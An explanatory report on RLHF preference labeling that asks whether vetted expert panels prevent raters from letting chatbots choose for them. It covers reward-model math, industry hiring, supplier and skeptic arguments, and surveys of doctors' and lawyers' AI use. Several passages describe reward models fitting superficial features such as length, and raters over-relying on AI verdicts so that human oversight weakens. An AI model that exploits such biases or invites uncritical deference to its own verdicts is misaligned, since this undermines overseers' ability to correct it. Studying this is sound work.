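# Credentialed Expert Panels as a Defense Against Model-Assisted Preference Labels

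## What preference labels are and why developers turned to paid experts

A preference label records which of two AI answers a person judged better, or how they rated a single answer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, buy these labels in bulk and use them to adjust how their models reply. The raters who sell these judgements mostly work remotely through online platforms, and some let a language model make the choice and submit it as their own. One proposed defense is to replace the large anonymous pools of raters with a smaller panel of vetted, well-paid professionals, so that doctors judge medical answers and lawyers judge legal ones. No known study has given experts and crowds the same preference task and counted how many labels in each group came from a model, so the argument has to rest on evidence gathered for other purposes.

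### From a click to a changed model

A preference label is a record of which of two model-written answers a rater chose. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure tablet, and the developer has its model write two answers. Answer A is three sentences long and warns that the combination can strain the kidneys. Answer B is a page long, with headings, and gives the same warning near the end. A rater reads both and clicks on A. The platform stores that choice with the question and both answers.

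*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the remaining steps of reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) as a pipeline. Raters rank answers, and if several raters judged the same pair, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a reward model on the results and uses it to fine-tune the language model.

A reward model is a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. It assigns each answer a number, r, and in the usual formulation the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person picks one answer over the other:

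P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded clicks as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read. The developer has the language model write many new answers, scores them, and adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model, as Coyne notes, and fit the language model directly to the labels. In both cases, no later step recovers how the rater came to choose A.

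A model-assisted label is one to which a language model's output contributed, whether or not the rules allowed it. The simplest case is a rater who pastes the question and both answers into a chatbot, asks which is better and copies its choice. A rater who uses the chatbot only to check a factual claim in one of the answers, and then decides alone, has also produced a model-assisted label, quite possibly a better one than they would have produced without help. When the assistance is undisclosed, the developer pays for a human preference but may unknowingly train its new model on an older model's preference, which it could have collected directly for less money.

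How much of this reaches the reward model depends on two quantities. The assistance rate, a, is the share of labels that are model-assisted. (It differs from the share of raters who have ever used a model: someone who consulted a chatbot once in a thousand labels counts fully in a survey of users and barely at all in a.) Uptake, d, is the probability that a rater who consults a model gives the model's answer in place of their own. The share of labels that carry the model's choice is then a × d, and the preference on record is a blend:

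recorded share for A = (1 − ad) × (human share for A) + ad × (model share for A)

In a hypothetical example, 60% of unaided raters prefer the short answer A, but the chatbot picks it only 10% of the time because it favors long, well-formatted text. If a is 0.4 and d is 0.6, 24% of the labels record the model's choice, and the recorded share for A falls to 48%, which makes the other answer the majority choice.

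Raters who consult the same few popular chatbots will tend to err in the same direction. Ordinary carelessness does less damage, since random mistakes go in both directions and a large sample dilutes them. Coyne lists two common ways to validate labels: comparing them with "gold" answers from the designers, and measuring how far raters agree with one another. Chatbot use weakens the second check because raters who asked the same chatbot will agree rather well. A developer who treats high agreement as a sign of quality could then trust the wrong batch.

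### From crowds to professionals

In the early years of chatbots, most labels came from crowds, large pools of raters whom platforms recruit without requiring a professional qualification. An expert panel is a smaller pool that admits only people with a particular degree, licence, job history or tested skill. During 2025 and 2026, the industry shifted its spending from crowds towards expert panels.

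The sharpest shift toward specialists was at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which called its raters "AI tutors". On 12 September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), citing Business Insider. In an email to staff quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the company wrote that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". At the same time, it promised to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. By March 2026 it was advertising for portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach its Grok chatbot about distressed debt and mortgage-backed securities, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026).

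The shift to paid experts did not go smoothly. In early June xAI paused hiring specialists after months of recruiting accountants, scientists and even comedians, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Less than a week later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the team had hundreds of experts. That figure doesn't show whether the tenfold growth xAI had announced took place, because the announcement gave no starting number.

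Rival developers mostly hire raters through outside firms. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI labs. Surge and Scale had earlier supplied the crowd workers who graded chatbot answers, and Scale has since advertised a pool of more than 700,000 people with degrees. Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, began directing its users to the same work in 2025. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the recruits included media producers and journalists by October 2026.

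Mercor best illustrates the growth. In November 2025 it was paying its professionals more than $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In November 2026 its chief executive, Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and had a network of more than five million experts.

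These figures on money and headcount show that buyers want professionals, but they don't show how the professionals work once hired. The five million is Mercor's own count, from an announcement to customers and investors, and August's 30,000 contractors would make up only about one in 170 of them. A network of that size is not a small closed panel, so if Mercor runs expert panels in the proposal's sense, they are the groups it assembles for particular projects.

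Job titles do not help much in telling a panel from a crowd either. In its advert *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor asks for current or recent master's study, or a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" plus two to three years' experience. Applicants talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and then take a short paid assessment. These "generalists" are admitted like members of an expert panel, but their task makes them look more like a crowd, since the advert does not tie the degree to the subject of the questions.

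### Why the buyers wanted experts

Developers turned to paid experts mainly because models had become too good for lay raters to grade. Almost anyone can say which of two birthday poems reads better, but very few people can say which of two plans for syndicating a leveraged loan would fail. Raters who cannot judge the substance rely on length, layout and a confident tone instead. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) note that reward models trained on preference data also tend to fit superficial features, including response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases.

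Foody argues from the commercial side that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models grow more capable. He sells that knowledge, so his claim is weak evidence on its own, but buyers' behavior is consistent with it. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes a rush to train models on professional expertise so that the models can take over junior employees' work, and cites reports that OpenAI was using former investment bankers and music students from Juilliard.

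There are signs that models have begun to outperform experts in medicine too. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a model grades answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. According to The Decoder's *openai says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors in September 2024 could still improve the answers of that period's models by editing them, although answers that doctors wrote without a model scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's newer models outscored the physicians without their help. This suggests that a conscientious doctor may have good reason to consult a model before choosing between two answers. It does not show that doctors have become useless as raters, because HealthBench tests how well they write answers, which is harder than choosing between two finished ones.

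None of these motives involves keeping chatbots out of the labels. Foody had every reason to list the advantages of experts, but the announcement does not mention this subject. Developers assembled this workforce to obtain knowledge that crowds lacked. Professionals may well use models less when a task forbids it, but the resulting protection against model-assisted labels would be a welcome by-product.

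### A real person, a qualified person, an unaided judgement

The phrase "human expert data" combines three properties: the rater is a real person, is qualified, and judged unaided. A rater can have some of these without the others. A crowd worker who carefully reads the two answers about ibuprofen and picks the wrong one is a real person judging unaided, but isn't qualified. The same may be true of a stranger using a cardiologist's login, even though the platform's records list a cardiologist. A cardiologist who pastes the two answers into a chatbot and submits its choice is real and qualified, but the label records the chatbot's judgment.

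A passport check can show that a real person opened the account, and a licence or skills test can show that this person knows medicine, but neither shows whether the person used a chatbot while labeling. The argument for expert panels as a defense therefore also has to assume that qualified people consult models less often, or defer to them less when they do. That might be true, but it doesn't follow from their being qualified.

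A developer should decide which of these properties matter based on what the label is for. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement to new cases, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have a say because they represent the public. Expertise matters a great deal for evidence about kidneys, and a label that a doctor reached with a chatbot's help could be good evidence. Coyne sees no need for special qualifications when the evidence is about what a community finds offensive. When raters count as representatives, a chatbot's choice would seem worthless, however sensible, because the chatbot represents nobody.

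### Experts increasingly write rubrics

Professionals still do some simple judging. Journalists, for instance, assess whether a model's text is clear, accurate and well structured, according to Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. But much expert work no longer involves choosing between pairs of answers. Mercor's generalists write research questions, answers and "evaluation materials". Such materials are usually rubrics, written lists of criteria that a grader, normally a model, applies to many answers. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the criteria should be explicit, organized, separable and independently checkable. HealthBench, the standard large example, involved 262 physicians who had practiced across 60 countries and contains 5,000 conversations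 and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

Gunjal and colleagues show how a rubric can take over the job of a reward model. Each criterion j has a weight w, and a judge model marks it as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Their scheme gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might have one of each: the answer warns about the kidneys (essential), refers the user to a pharmacist (important), mentions an alternative painkiller (optional), and does not tell the user to stop the blood-pressure tablet (pitfall). An answer that meets every criterion except the pharmacist referral scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. For each training question,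 the language model writes sixteen answers and the judge model scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

A model-assisted rubric can have more influence than a model-assisted click, because a click affects one pair while a rubric steers every answer that the model writes to that question in training. Unlike a click, a rubric leaves text that a reviewer can inspect, but the trained model's performance may not reveal who or what wrote it. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others, with the judge this time reading the whole rubric and giving a single overall mark. Training with physicians' rubrics produced a score of 34.8%. Rubrics written by a language model produced 35.9% when it could see a reference answer and 32.0% when it could not. Marking answers out of ten without a rubric produced 23.9%.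 Gunjal and colleagues treat the top two results as comparable, though the test covered only one small model in one field. On that evidence, a developer who paid for physicians' rubrics and received a chatbot's would not have noticed from the scores, provided the chatbot had a good answer to work from.

Chen and colleagues cite PRBench and ProfBench, two sets of professional criteria that experts wrote without a language model. They also report that developers are pushed towards automation because expert writing is expensive, and they describe a compromise in which a model drafts the rubric and experts correct it. In that case, the developer knows that the rubric is model-assisted.

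## The case for expert panels and the cases against them

The companies that sell expert labels make the fullest case for expert panels, and they profit if buyers believe it. Skeptics doubt that professionals work without help from a model, and advocates of representation question whether professionals should decide at all. A fourth group, mostly researchers who study human oversight of AI, sees little wrong with an expert consulting a model and checking its output.

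### Suppliers: experts can judge alone and have something to lose

In September 2026, Cox reported in the 404 Media news article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. Two of Cox's sources had worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson replied that the company hires experts for their "expertise and judgement" and that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. The spokesperson added that Mercor invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it catches.

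The case for expert panels combines a claim about ability with a claim about deterrence. On ability, *Subject Matter Expert RLHF*, a sales page from the long-established data supplier Appen, makes the usual point that crowds cannot judge specialist answers. Appen also promises to check candidates' degrees and test them in their field. If the testing works, it removes one motive for cheating, because a rater who can see which answer is wrong has less need to ask a chatbot.

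Suppliers also argue that a chatbot's choice is a poor substitute for an expert's. *Staying Human*, written by three employees of the supplier micro1, argues that a model's feedback inherits the biases and gaps of its training data. It adds that once the model in training is as capable as the best available grader, no stronger model remains to teach it, and only human experts can supply new information. It responds to a study by Lee and colleagues in which people liked the output of models trained on AI labels about as much as that of models trained on human labels, although the AI labels could be more than ten times cheaper. The study used summaries of Reddit posts and short dialogues, which *Staying Human* considers easy material, unlike medicine or finance.

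A source with no commercial interest gives this some support. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compared leading models with human experts on five datasets from three specialist domains, and the models did worse. Those models are now old, however, and the result concerns how well models annotate, not whether experts avoid using them. Scale AI's chief executive, Jason Droege, wrote in a memo reported by Axios (2026) that reliability "depends on human intelligence". This is weaker support than it sounds, because he was describing engineers whom Scale sends to its customers.

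The deterrence claim is easier to assess as a small calculation. Suppose that letting a chatbot choose saves a rater effort worth s, that the chance of getting caught is p, and that removal would cost the rater L. Cheating then pays when

s > p × L

Suppliers can argue that an expert panel raises both the chance of catching a labeler who uses AI (p) and what the labeler loses if caught (L). According to The Lowdown's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), which reposts a Wall Street Journal article, a dermatologist can make $250 an hour in this work, and Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software intended to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A hypothetical dermatologist who expects another 100 hours of work and has no other use for the time would lose $25,000 if Mercor removed her. A 1% chance of getting caught is therefore an expected loss of $250, or an hour's pay, which is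 far more than a chatbot would save her on a quick comparison.

But L is only the difference between what she earns from this job and from her next best one. If she could earn $200 an hour in a clinic instead, removal would cost her $5,000, and the same 1% risk comes to $50, or twelve minutes' pay. High pay therefore deters best when the rater would earn much less elsewhere, which may not be true of a successful specialist. The risk to a doctor's reputation and licence could make up for the weaker deterrent. However, the only penalty in Mercor's statement is removal from the project, and a rater's reputation suffers only if colleagues or a licensing body find out.

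The remaining argument for expert panels is that experts are few enough to know and supervise. Mercor's staff review each applicant's AI interview, according to Fortune (2026), but some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Other contractors supervise them. These supervisors are instructed not to use AI-detection software, which the document describes as unreliable, and not to tell suspects what gave them away. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work.

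When a rater only clicks on a preference, there is no wording or punctuation to examine, so only the rater's speed could reveal that a model made the choice. Appen asks its experts to justify each choice in writing, which gives reviewers text to check, but clues in the text can mislead. Mercor's *LLM Usage Policy* forbids workers to have a model judge responses or write justifications, yet it lets them use one to correct grammar and lightly refine their phrasing. Punctuation typical of a chatbot may therefore appear in a justification that reflects the worker's own judgement.

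The suppliers' case holds only if qualified people can do the task unaided and the fear of removal keeps most of them from cheating. A trial could test it by giving an expert panel and a crowd the same pairs to label under the same ban on model assistance. If the panel's rate of assistance were no lower than the crowd's, the defense would have failed.

### Skeptics: professionals bring their habits and get tired

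Some skeptics doubt that the panelists are really experts. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli calls Scale AI's recruitment of highly educated raters "window dressing" for investors. Drawing on leaked documents and an investigation by Africa Uncensored, Casilli argues that Scale hired large numbers of people without proper vetting, and that thousands of well-qualified "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages.

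Scale's "Bulba Experts" program, which helped train Google's AI, is the most damaging example. According to internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine and summarized in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including "GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. Scale disputed the story and said that its safeguards removed spam before customers received anything. A supplier could also reply that the spam resulted from a lack of vetting, which is an argument for better panels. A supplier could say the same about the black market in European AI-training accounts that AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes.

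The more serious objection applies even if every credential is genuine. Employers, universities and clients have spent several years encouraging professionals to use language models, so a panel that recruits from law firms and banks will recruit people who routinely consult one. Crowd workers without office jobs may have had less practice, in which case a credential check would select for the habit the developer wants to exclude. Surveys can measure how common the habit is among professionals, but the objection holds only if they would also continue it despite an explicit ban.

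Working conditions give people a reason to break the ban. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026), follows a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her job to ChatGPT. On her first Mercor project she wrote questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria, and each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she started and was soon cancelled. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction call. She assessed chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, and worked until she had to sleep.

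Others in the feature had similar nights. Almost Social (2026) quotes a passage in which workers ask on Slack how long a batch of tasks will last, get no answer, and trade tips for staying awake. Bianet reports that the recruits include full-time employees who do this work after hours. Longreads, which also excerpts the feature, quotes Dzieza on the "mysterious" productivity metrics that determine who keeps earning. In the calculation above, long tasks raise s, and projects that can disappear within days lower L.

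The experts' work is also getting harder as models improve. In The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a linguistics expert said he used to find three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model could not do, but only one or two with its successor, GPT-5. Finding such tasks is a different job from choosing between two answers, but an expert who spends the week failing to find a model's mistakes may well start to trust it.

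One contractor who had used AI told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and said they felt no joy in the work. Another avoided chatbots' influence by choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, which no developer would want. Experts can take milder shortcuts too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that they can judge citation quality lazily or by heuristics, and that designers often give them few criteria because prescribing any would seem presumptuous.

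These accounts establish motives, and the contractors' statements to Cox show that some people act on them. But this evidence doesn't measure how often that happens or compare experts with crowd workers. The skeptics would be wrong if professionals who use models every day in their own jobs mostly avoided using them when a labeling task forbade it, even late in a long shift. Casilli's complaint would still hold, because it concerns people who should not have been on the panel in the first place.

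### Representation: even unaided experts may be the wrong people

Even if a panel obeys the ban perfectly, so that a × d is zero and no label carries a model's choice, the labels show only what the panel prefers. Suppose a user asks about mild back pain, and one answer urges them to see a doctor while the other explains how to manage it at home. If 85% of doctors but only 50% of the public favor the first answer, an honest panel of doctors will train the reward model to rate the first as clearly better, and the public's view will be missing from the data.

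Coyne makes the philosophical version of this objection. On questions where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, raters cannot supply evidence of a right answer. They might still have authority to decide, as a legislature does, but Coyne thinks the raters must then be a random or representative sample of the population and the developer must consent to be bound by their decisions, and a medical degree ensures neither.

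Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether a widely used product should refuse to discuss it is a political decision, and a panel of political scientists would have no special right to make it. There is also a risk that a developer will use a panel to avoid responsibility while keeping control. It can select raters who agree with its own views, discard those who don't, and present the result as the judgement of independent experts.

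Coyne still wants experts for factual questions, and would largely leave a chatbot's tone to its developer, who owns the product and has a reputation at stake. So even Coyne, the objection's best defender, doesn't claim that experts should never decide what everyone's AI prefers. Whether to use experts then depends largely on how a developer sorts its questions, and many questions mix fact with value. In the back-pain example, doctors know how often mild pain signals something serious, but it is partly up to the patient how much risk justifies an appointment that may turn out to be unnecessary.

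*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that datasets should keep each rater's label instead of merging them into one verdict. After a majority vote, a pair on which raters split 51 to 49 looks the same as one on which they split 99 to 1, and a reward model trained on the verdicts learns equal confidence in both. With the individual labels, it could learn how divided people are. A small panel drawn from one profession makes that harder to learn because it leaves out some of the people who would have disagreed.

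*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a practical alternative to expert panels, a dataset built from the ratings of 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters were asked to follow their own thoughts and feelings, not an outside rubric. The recruitment vendor's hourly rates ranged from $28 to $90, depending on country and education, so a developer can spend well above typical crowd rates without restricting the pool to one profession.

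The arguments against expert panels do not justify relying on the ordinary crowd. People who sign up to a labeling platform are not a random sample of any population, and if they consult the same few chatbots, the differences that critics of panels want to record will shrink. These critics arguably need unaided labels more than the suppliers do.

The practical objection holds only if many labels depend on values and experts' values differ from the public's. If a panel and a representative sample gave much the same spread of answers to questions about values, the harm would disappear. The claim about authority would still stand, because it concerns who is entitled to decide. To rebut it, an opponent would have to show that developers are entitled to settle these questions themselves or delegate them to whomever they like.

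### Assistance: a checked judgement is still the expert's

One argument against banning chatbots is that experts who consult them can still make their own judgments, just as a pharmacist who looks up a rare drug interaction still gives her own advice. On this view, a ban makes labels worse because experts must judge increasingly hard answers with fewer tools than they would use at work.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed the idea furthest, under the name "rater assistance". In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue that humans and AI have different weaknesses, so a person with the right help can give better feedback than either would alone. They warn that without help, people will increasingly reward answers that look good but aren't. In their fact-checking experiments, search results and quoted evidence helped people judge the cases on which the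 AI was unsure, while showing them the AI's verdict and explanation led them to over-rely on it. The company's wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also recommends assistance but warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it, which could make the human pointless.

A similar compromise exists in academic peer review, where unpaid experts judge difficult work. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, ran its 2026 reviewing under two policies. One banned language models. The other let reviewers ask a model to explain background concepts, find related work and polish their prose, but not to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Reviewers remained responsible for every word. ICML also reserved the right to assign some reviewers to a policy at random and compare the outcomes, an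 experiment that a labeling company could copy.

Some suppliers of expert labels already allow model assistance. Appen, which sells expert judgement, also promotes "co-annotation" by models and people, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. Mercor tells its workers to use AI only for assistance and not as a replacement, but the permitted uses it lists are all linguistic. If a pharmacist asks a chatbot about a drug interaction and then picks an answer herself, her use of AI is on neither the policy's permitted list nor its forbidden one.

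This camp objects to treating every unit of a × d as contamination, since help can improve a label. The argument needs the expert to check properly, however, and above all to notice when the model is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define a measure that isolates this:

q₀ = P(human right | model wrong)

Overall accuracy can rise even as q₀ falls. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Without help, an expert gets 60 of those 80 right, plus 12 of the 20 the model gets wrong, for a total of 72. With the model's help, she gets 76 of the 80 but only 5 of the 20, for a total of 81. The developer has paid her for only one more correct answer than the model would have given alone, and she has corrected seven fewer of the model's errors than she would have without help.

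If q₀ fell like this among experts, the simple case for lifting the ban would fail, though there might still be a case for allowing help that withholds the verdict. Shi and colleagues observed such a fall with both kinds of help they tested, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model's suggestions pulled raters' labels towards its own. But the raters in both studies were online workers, not professionals judging their own field. The case for lifting the ban is also strongest when experts use models openly, because a developer can compare assisted labels with the rest only if it knows from the start which are which. Checking also helps little on questions of taste or politics, which have no correct answer to check against.

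### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is moral and no measurement will end it. The rest comes down to six questions:

- How heavily do the professionals whom suppliers recruit use language models in their own work? The skeptics need the answer to be "heavily"; the suppliers can concede it if the habit stops at a ban.
- When a task forbids models, is the assistance rate lower in an expert panel than in a crowd? Suppliers predict a clear gap, and skeptics little or none.
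- How much does a credential check establish about the person at the keyboard?
- When an expert consults a model, how often does the label change, and how often for the better? Those who would lift the ban expect experts to catch the model's mistakes where online workers often miss them.
- How much more does an expert label cost, and does the extra money buy unaided judgement or only knowledge?
- On questions that no fact settles, how far do a small panel's preferences differ from those of the people who will use the model?

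## How much professionals use language models in their own work

Most doctors and lawyers surveyed now use AI at work, and they seem to use it more than employees in general. This supports the skeptics' premise that professionals will bring the habit to a labeling job. But the surveys count almost any use of AI, so a figure such as 72% of doctors can't be used as an estimate of the assistance rate.

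### Physicians

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). "Augmented intelligence" is the association's term for AI. *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), its press release, reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices.

The 81% figure is too high as a measure of use. In the full report, it covers "any awareness or use" and combines two groups. In the first, 72% of doctors picked at least one item from a list of 17 uses of AI that they might "currently incorporate" into their practice. In the second, 9% were not sure which uses their practice offered. The remaining 19% reported none. The better figure for use is therefore 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Only 1,342 doctors answered this question, 350 fewer than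 the headline sample. If none of those 350 used AI, the share would fall to 57%.

Much of this use has little to do with judging medical answers. Between 28% and 30% of doctors used AI for each of three kinds of paperwork: discharge instructions and care plans, billing codes and visit notes, and summaries of patients' charts. A doctor whose hospital has installed note-taking software counts as a user even if she has never asked a chatbot what to prescribe. Two other uses are closer to what a rater does. About 39% of doctors used AI to summarize research and standards of care, three times the 2024 share, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%.

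Doctors' personal use of AI may matter as much as their use at work, since most raters work remotely. Outside work, 77% of the doctors used some AI system at least once a week, and 35% did so daily. But the question covered AI-assisted internet search and customer service chatbots as well as ChatGPT, so a doctor who regularly searches the web could be counted without ever using a chatbot.

### Lawyers

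Two surveys of lawyers from autumn 2025 seem to conflict. 8am, which sells software to law firms, found that 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for work (LawNext, 2026). The comparable headline figure in Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) is 40%.

Most of the difference arises because 8am's headline figure counts people and Thomson Reuters' counts organizations. In 8am's survey, 46% of firms had adopted general-purpose tools. In Thomson Reuters' survey, 57% of respondents personally used public tools like ChatGPT for work. The gap between the headline figures is 29 points, but it shrinks to 12 when both figures count people and to 6 when both count organizations. For an expert panel, the figures for people matter more, because a lawyer who rates answers at home in the evening can use a public tool even if her firm hasn't bought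 one.

Differences between the samples could easily account for the rest. 8am surveyed more than 1,300 people, of whom 47% were partners, 24% paralegals and 12% administrative or support staff, so many of them could not join a panel of lawyers. About 83% worked alone or in firms of two to five lawyers. Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,514 people in 27 countries, including tax accountants and corporate risk staff.

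Thomson Reuters drew its sample from its own lists and admitted only people who were familiar with AI, which probably raised its figures. If one professional in five failed this screen and none of them used AI, the share using public tools would be 46%, not 57%. 8am's figure for personal use rose from 27% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, then to 69% in the latest edition. Lawyers may have changed their habits that fast, but a change in who answered could also produce such a jump. Both companies sell technology to these professions and benefit when lawyers believe that their colleagues have already adopted AI.

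Lawyers' use looks more like a rater's task than most of the doctors' use does. In Thomson Reuters' survey, 80% of the legal professionals who used generative AI used it for research, and 74% used it to review documents. Someone who routinely has a model read a contract and point out its weaknesses would find it natural to have one read two chatbot answers.

### Whether credentials go with heavier use

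The polling company Gallup provides a baseline for these percentages. It regularly asks US employees how often they use AI in their role, with options from daily to never, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). Gallup surveyed 23,068 employees in August 2025, the month before 8am's survey began, as Kemp reports in *AI Use at Work Rises*. The newest figures, for August 2026, come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

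| Who answered | Daily | Several times a week or more | At all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals, autumn 2025 (LawNext) | 28% | 59% | 81% |
| All US employees, August 2025 (Kemp) | 10% | 23% | 45% |
| All US employees, August 2026 (Gallup) | 16% | 32% | 53% |

In 2025, legal professionals surveyed by 8am were 1.8 times as likely to use AI at all as employees surveyed by Gallup, and 2.8 times as likely to use it daily. Gallup defined "at all" as at least a few times a year. The true gap could be larger, because 8am asked only about generative AI while Gallup counted any kind. It could also be smaller, if lawyers who like AI were more likely to answer 8am's survey. Gallup also has an interest in the results because it sells employers advice on AI adoption, but it recruits its panel at random, so enthusiasts have less chance to volunteer.

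Software developers probably use AI more than either profession. Gallup's nearest category is the technology industry, where 44% of employees used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and at most 17% in each of the other seven industries.

College graduates also use AI at work more than workers overall. In September 2025, the Pew Research Center asked workers how much of their work they did with AI. Among those with at least a bachelor's degree, 28% did at least some of it with AI, up from 20% a year earlier (The Spokesman-Review, 2025). eWeek's *1 in 5 US Workers Now Use AI on the Job* reports a share of 21% for all workers, from a sample of 5,010. Lin, writing about the same survey, attributes most of the year's rise to graduates.

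A survey of 1,163 adults on the University of Chicago's AmeriSpeak panel found a steeper rise in use with education. The EDU Ledger's *AI use widespread for personal tasks but lags in workplace* reports that 33% of workers with a degree use AI professionally, compared with 20% of those with some college and 12% of those with a high-school education. Among workers who had used a chatbot for work, Pew Research Center (2025) found that use for research differed by education and that graduates were more likely to use one for some tasks.

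Pew's newest survey report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), breaks chatbot use down by income instead of education. Of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, 49% had ever used a chatbot. The share was 41% in lower-income families, 49% in middle-income ones and 66% in upper-income ones. Income is only a rough stand-in for credentials, but the well-paid specialists whom suppliers want would mostly fall in the upper-income group.

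So people with credentials do use models more, though perhaps only because people with degrees more often have desk jobs. For labeling, the professionals should be compared with crowd raters, which is harder because none of these baselines measures crowd raters. The employees Gallup surveyed include many people who rarely sit at a computer, whereas crowd raters work at one and have chosen to earn money by judging chatbots. Crowd raters may well use models more than the average employee does, in which case the professionals' lead over them would be smaller than the table suggests, or might not exist.

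### From a habit at work to a label

Estimates of use at work depend on whether a survey asks about "AI" or chatbots, since "AI" covers more. In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees and found that 50% used AI in their role at least a few times a year (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). In the same month, Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Both surveys used randomly recruited panels, so much of the 12-point gap probably comes from the questions. The 38% figure is more relevant here, since a rater who wants a machine to choose between two answers needs something like a chatbot.

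Even careful surveys miss people, and respondents can use AI without knowing it. Counting refusals and dropouts at every stage, only 3% of the people Pew first tried to recruit ended up answering, although Pew weights its results to match the population. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a survey in which only 36% of respondents realized that certain common products, such as navigation apps, contained AI. Unknowing use matters less for labeling, because people who paste two answers into a chatbot know they are using one.

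A larger difficulty is that most users don't use AI for much of the day. According to the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, 45.2% of workers used generative AI on the job in May 2026, but its use took up only 6.3% of all working time (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). If users work average hours, that comes to about 14% of their time, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes another US survey with a similar pattern, in which adoption was widespread across professions but shallow within them.

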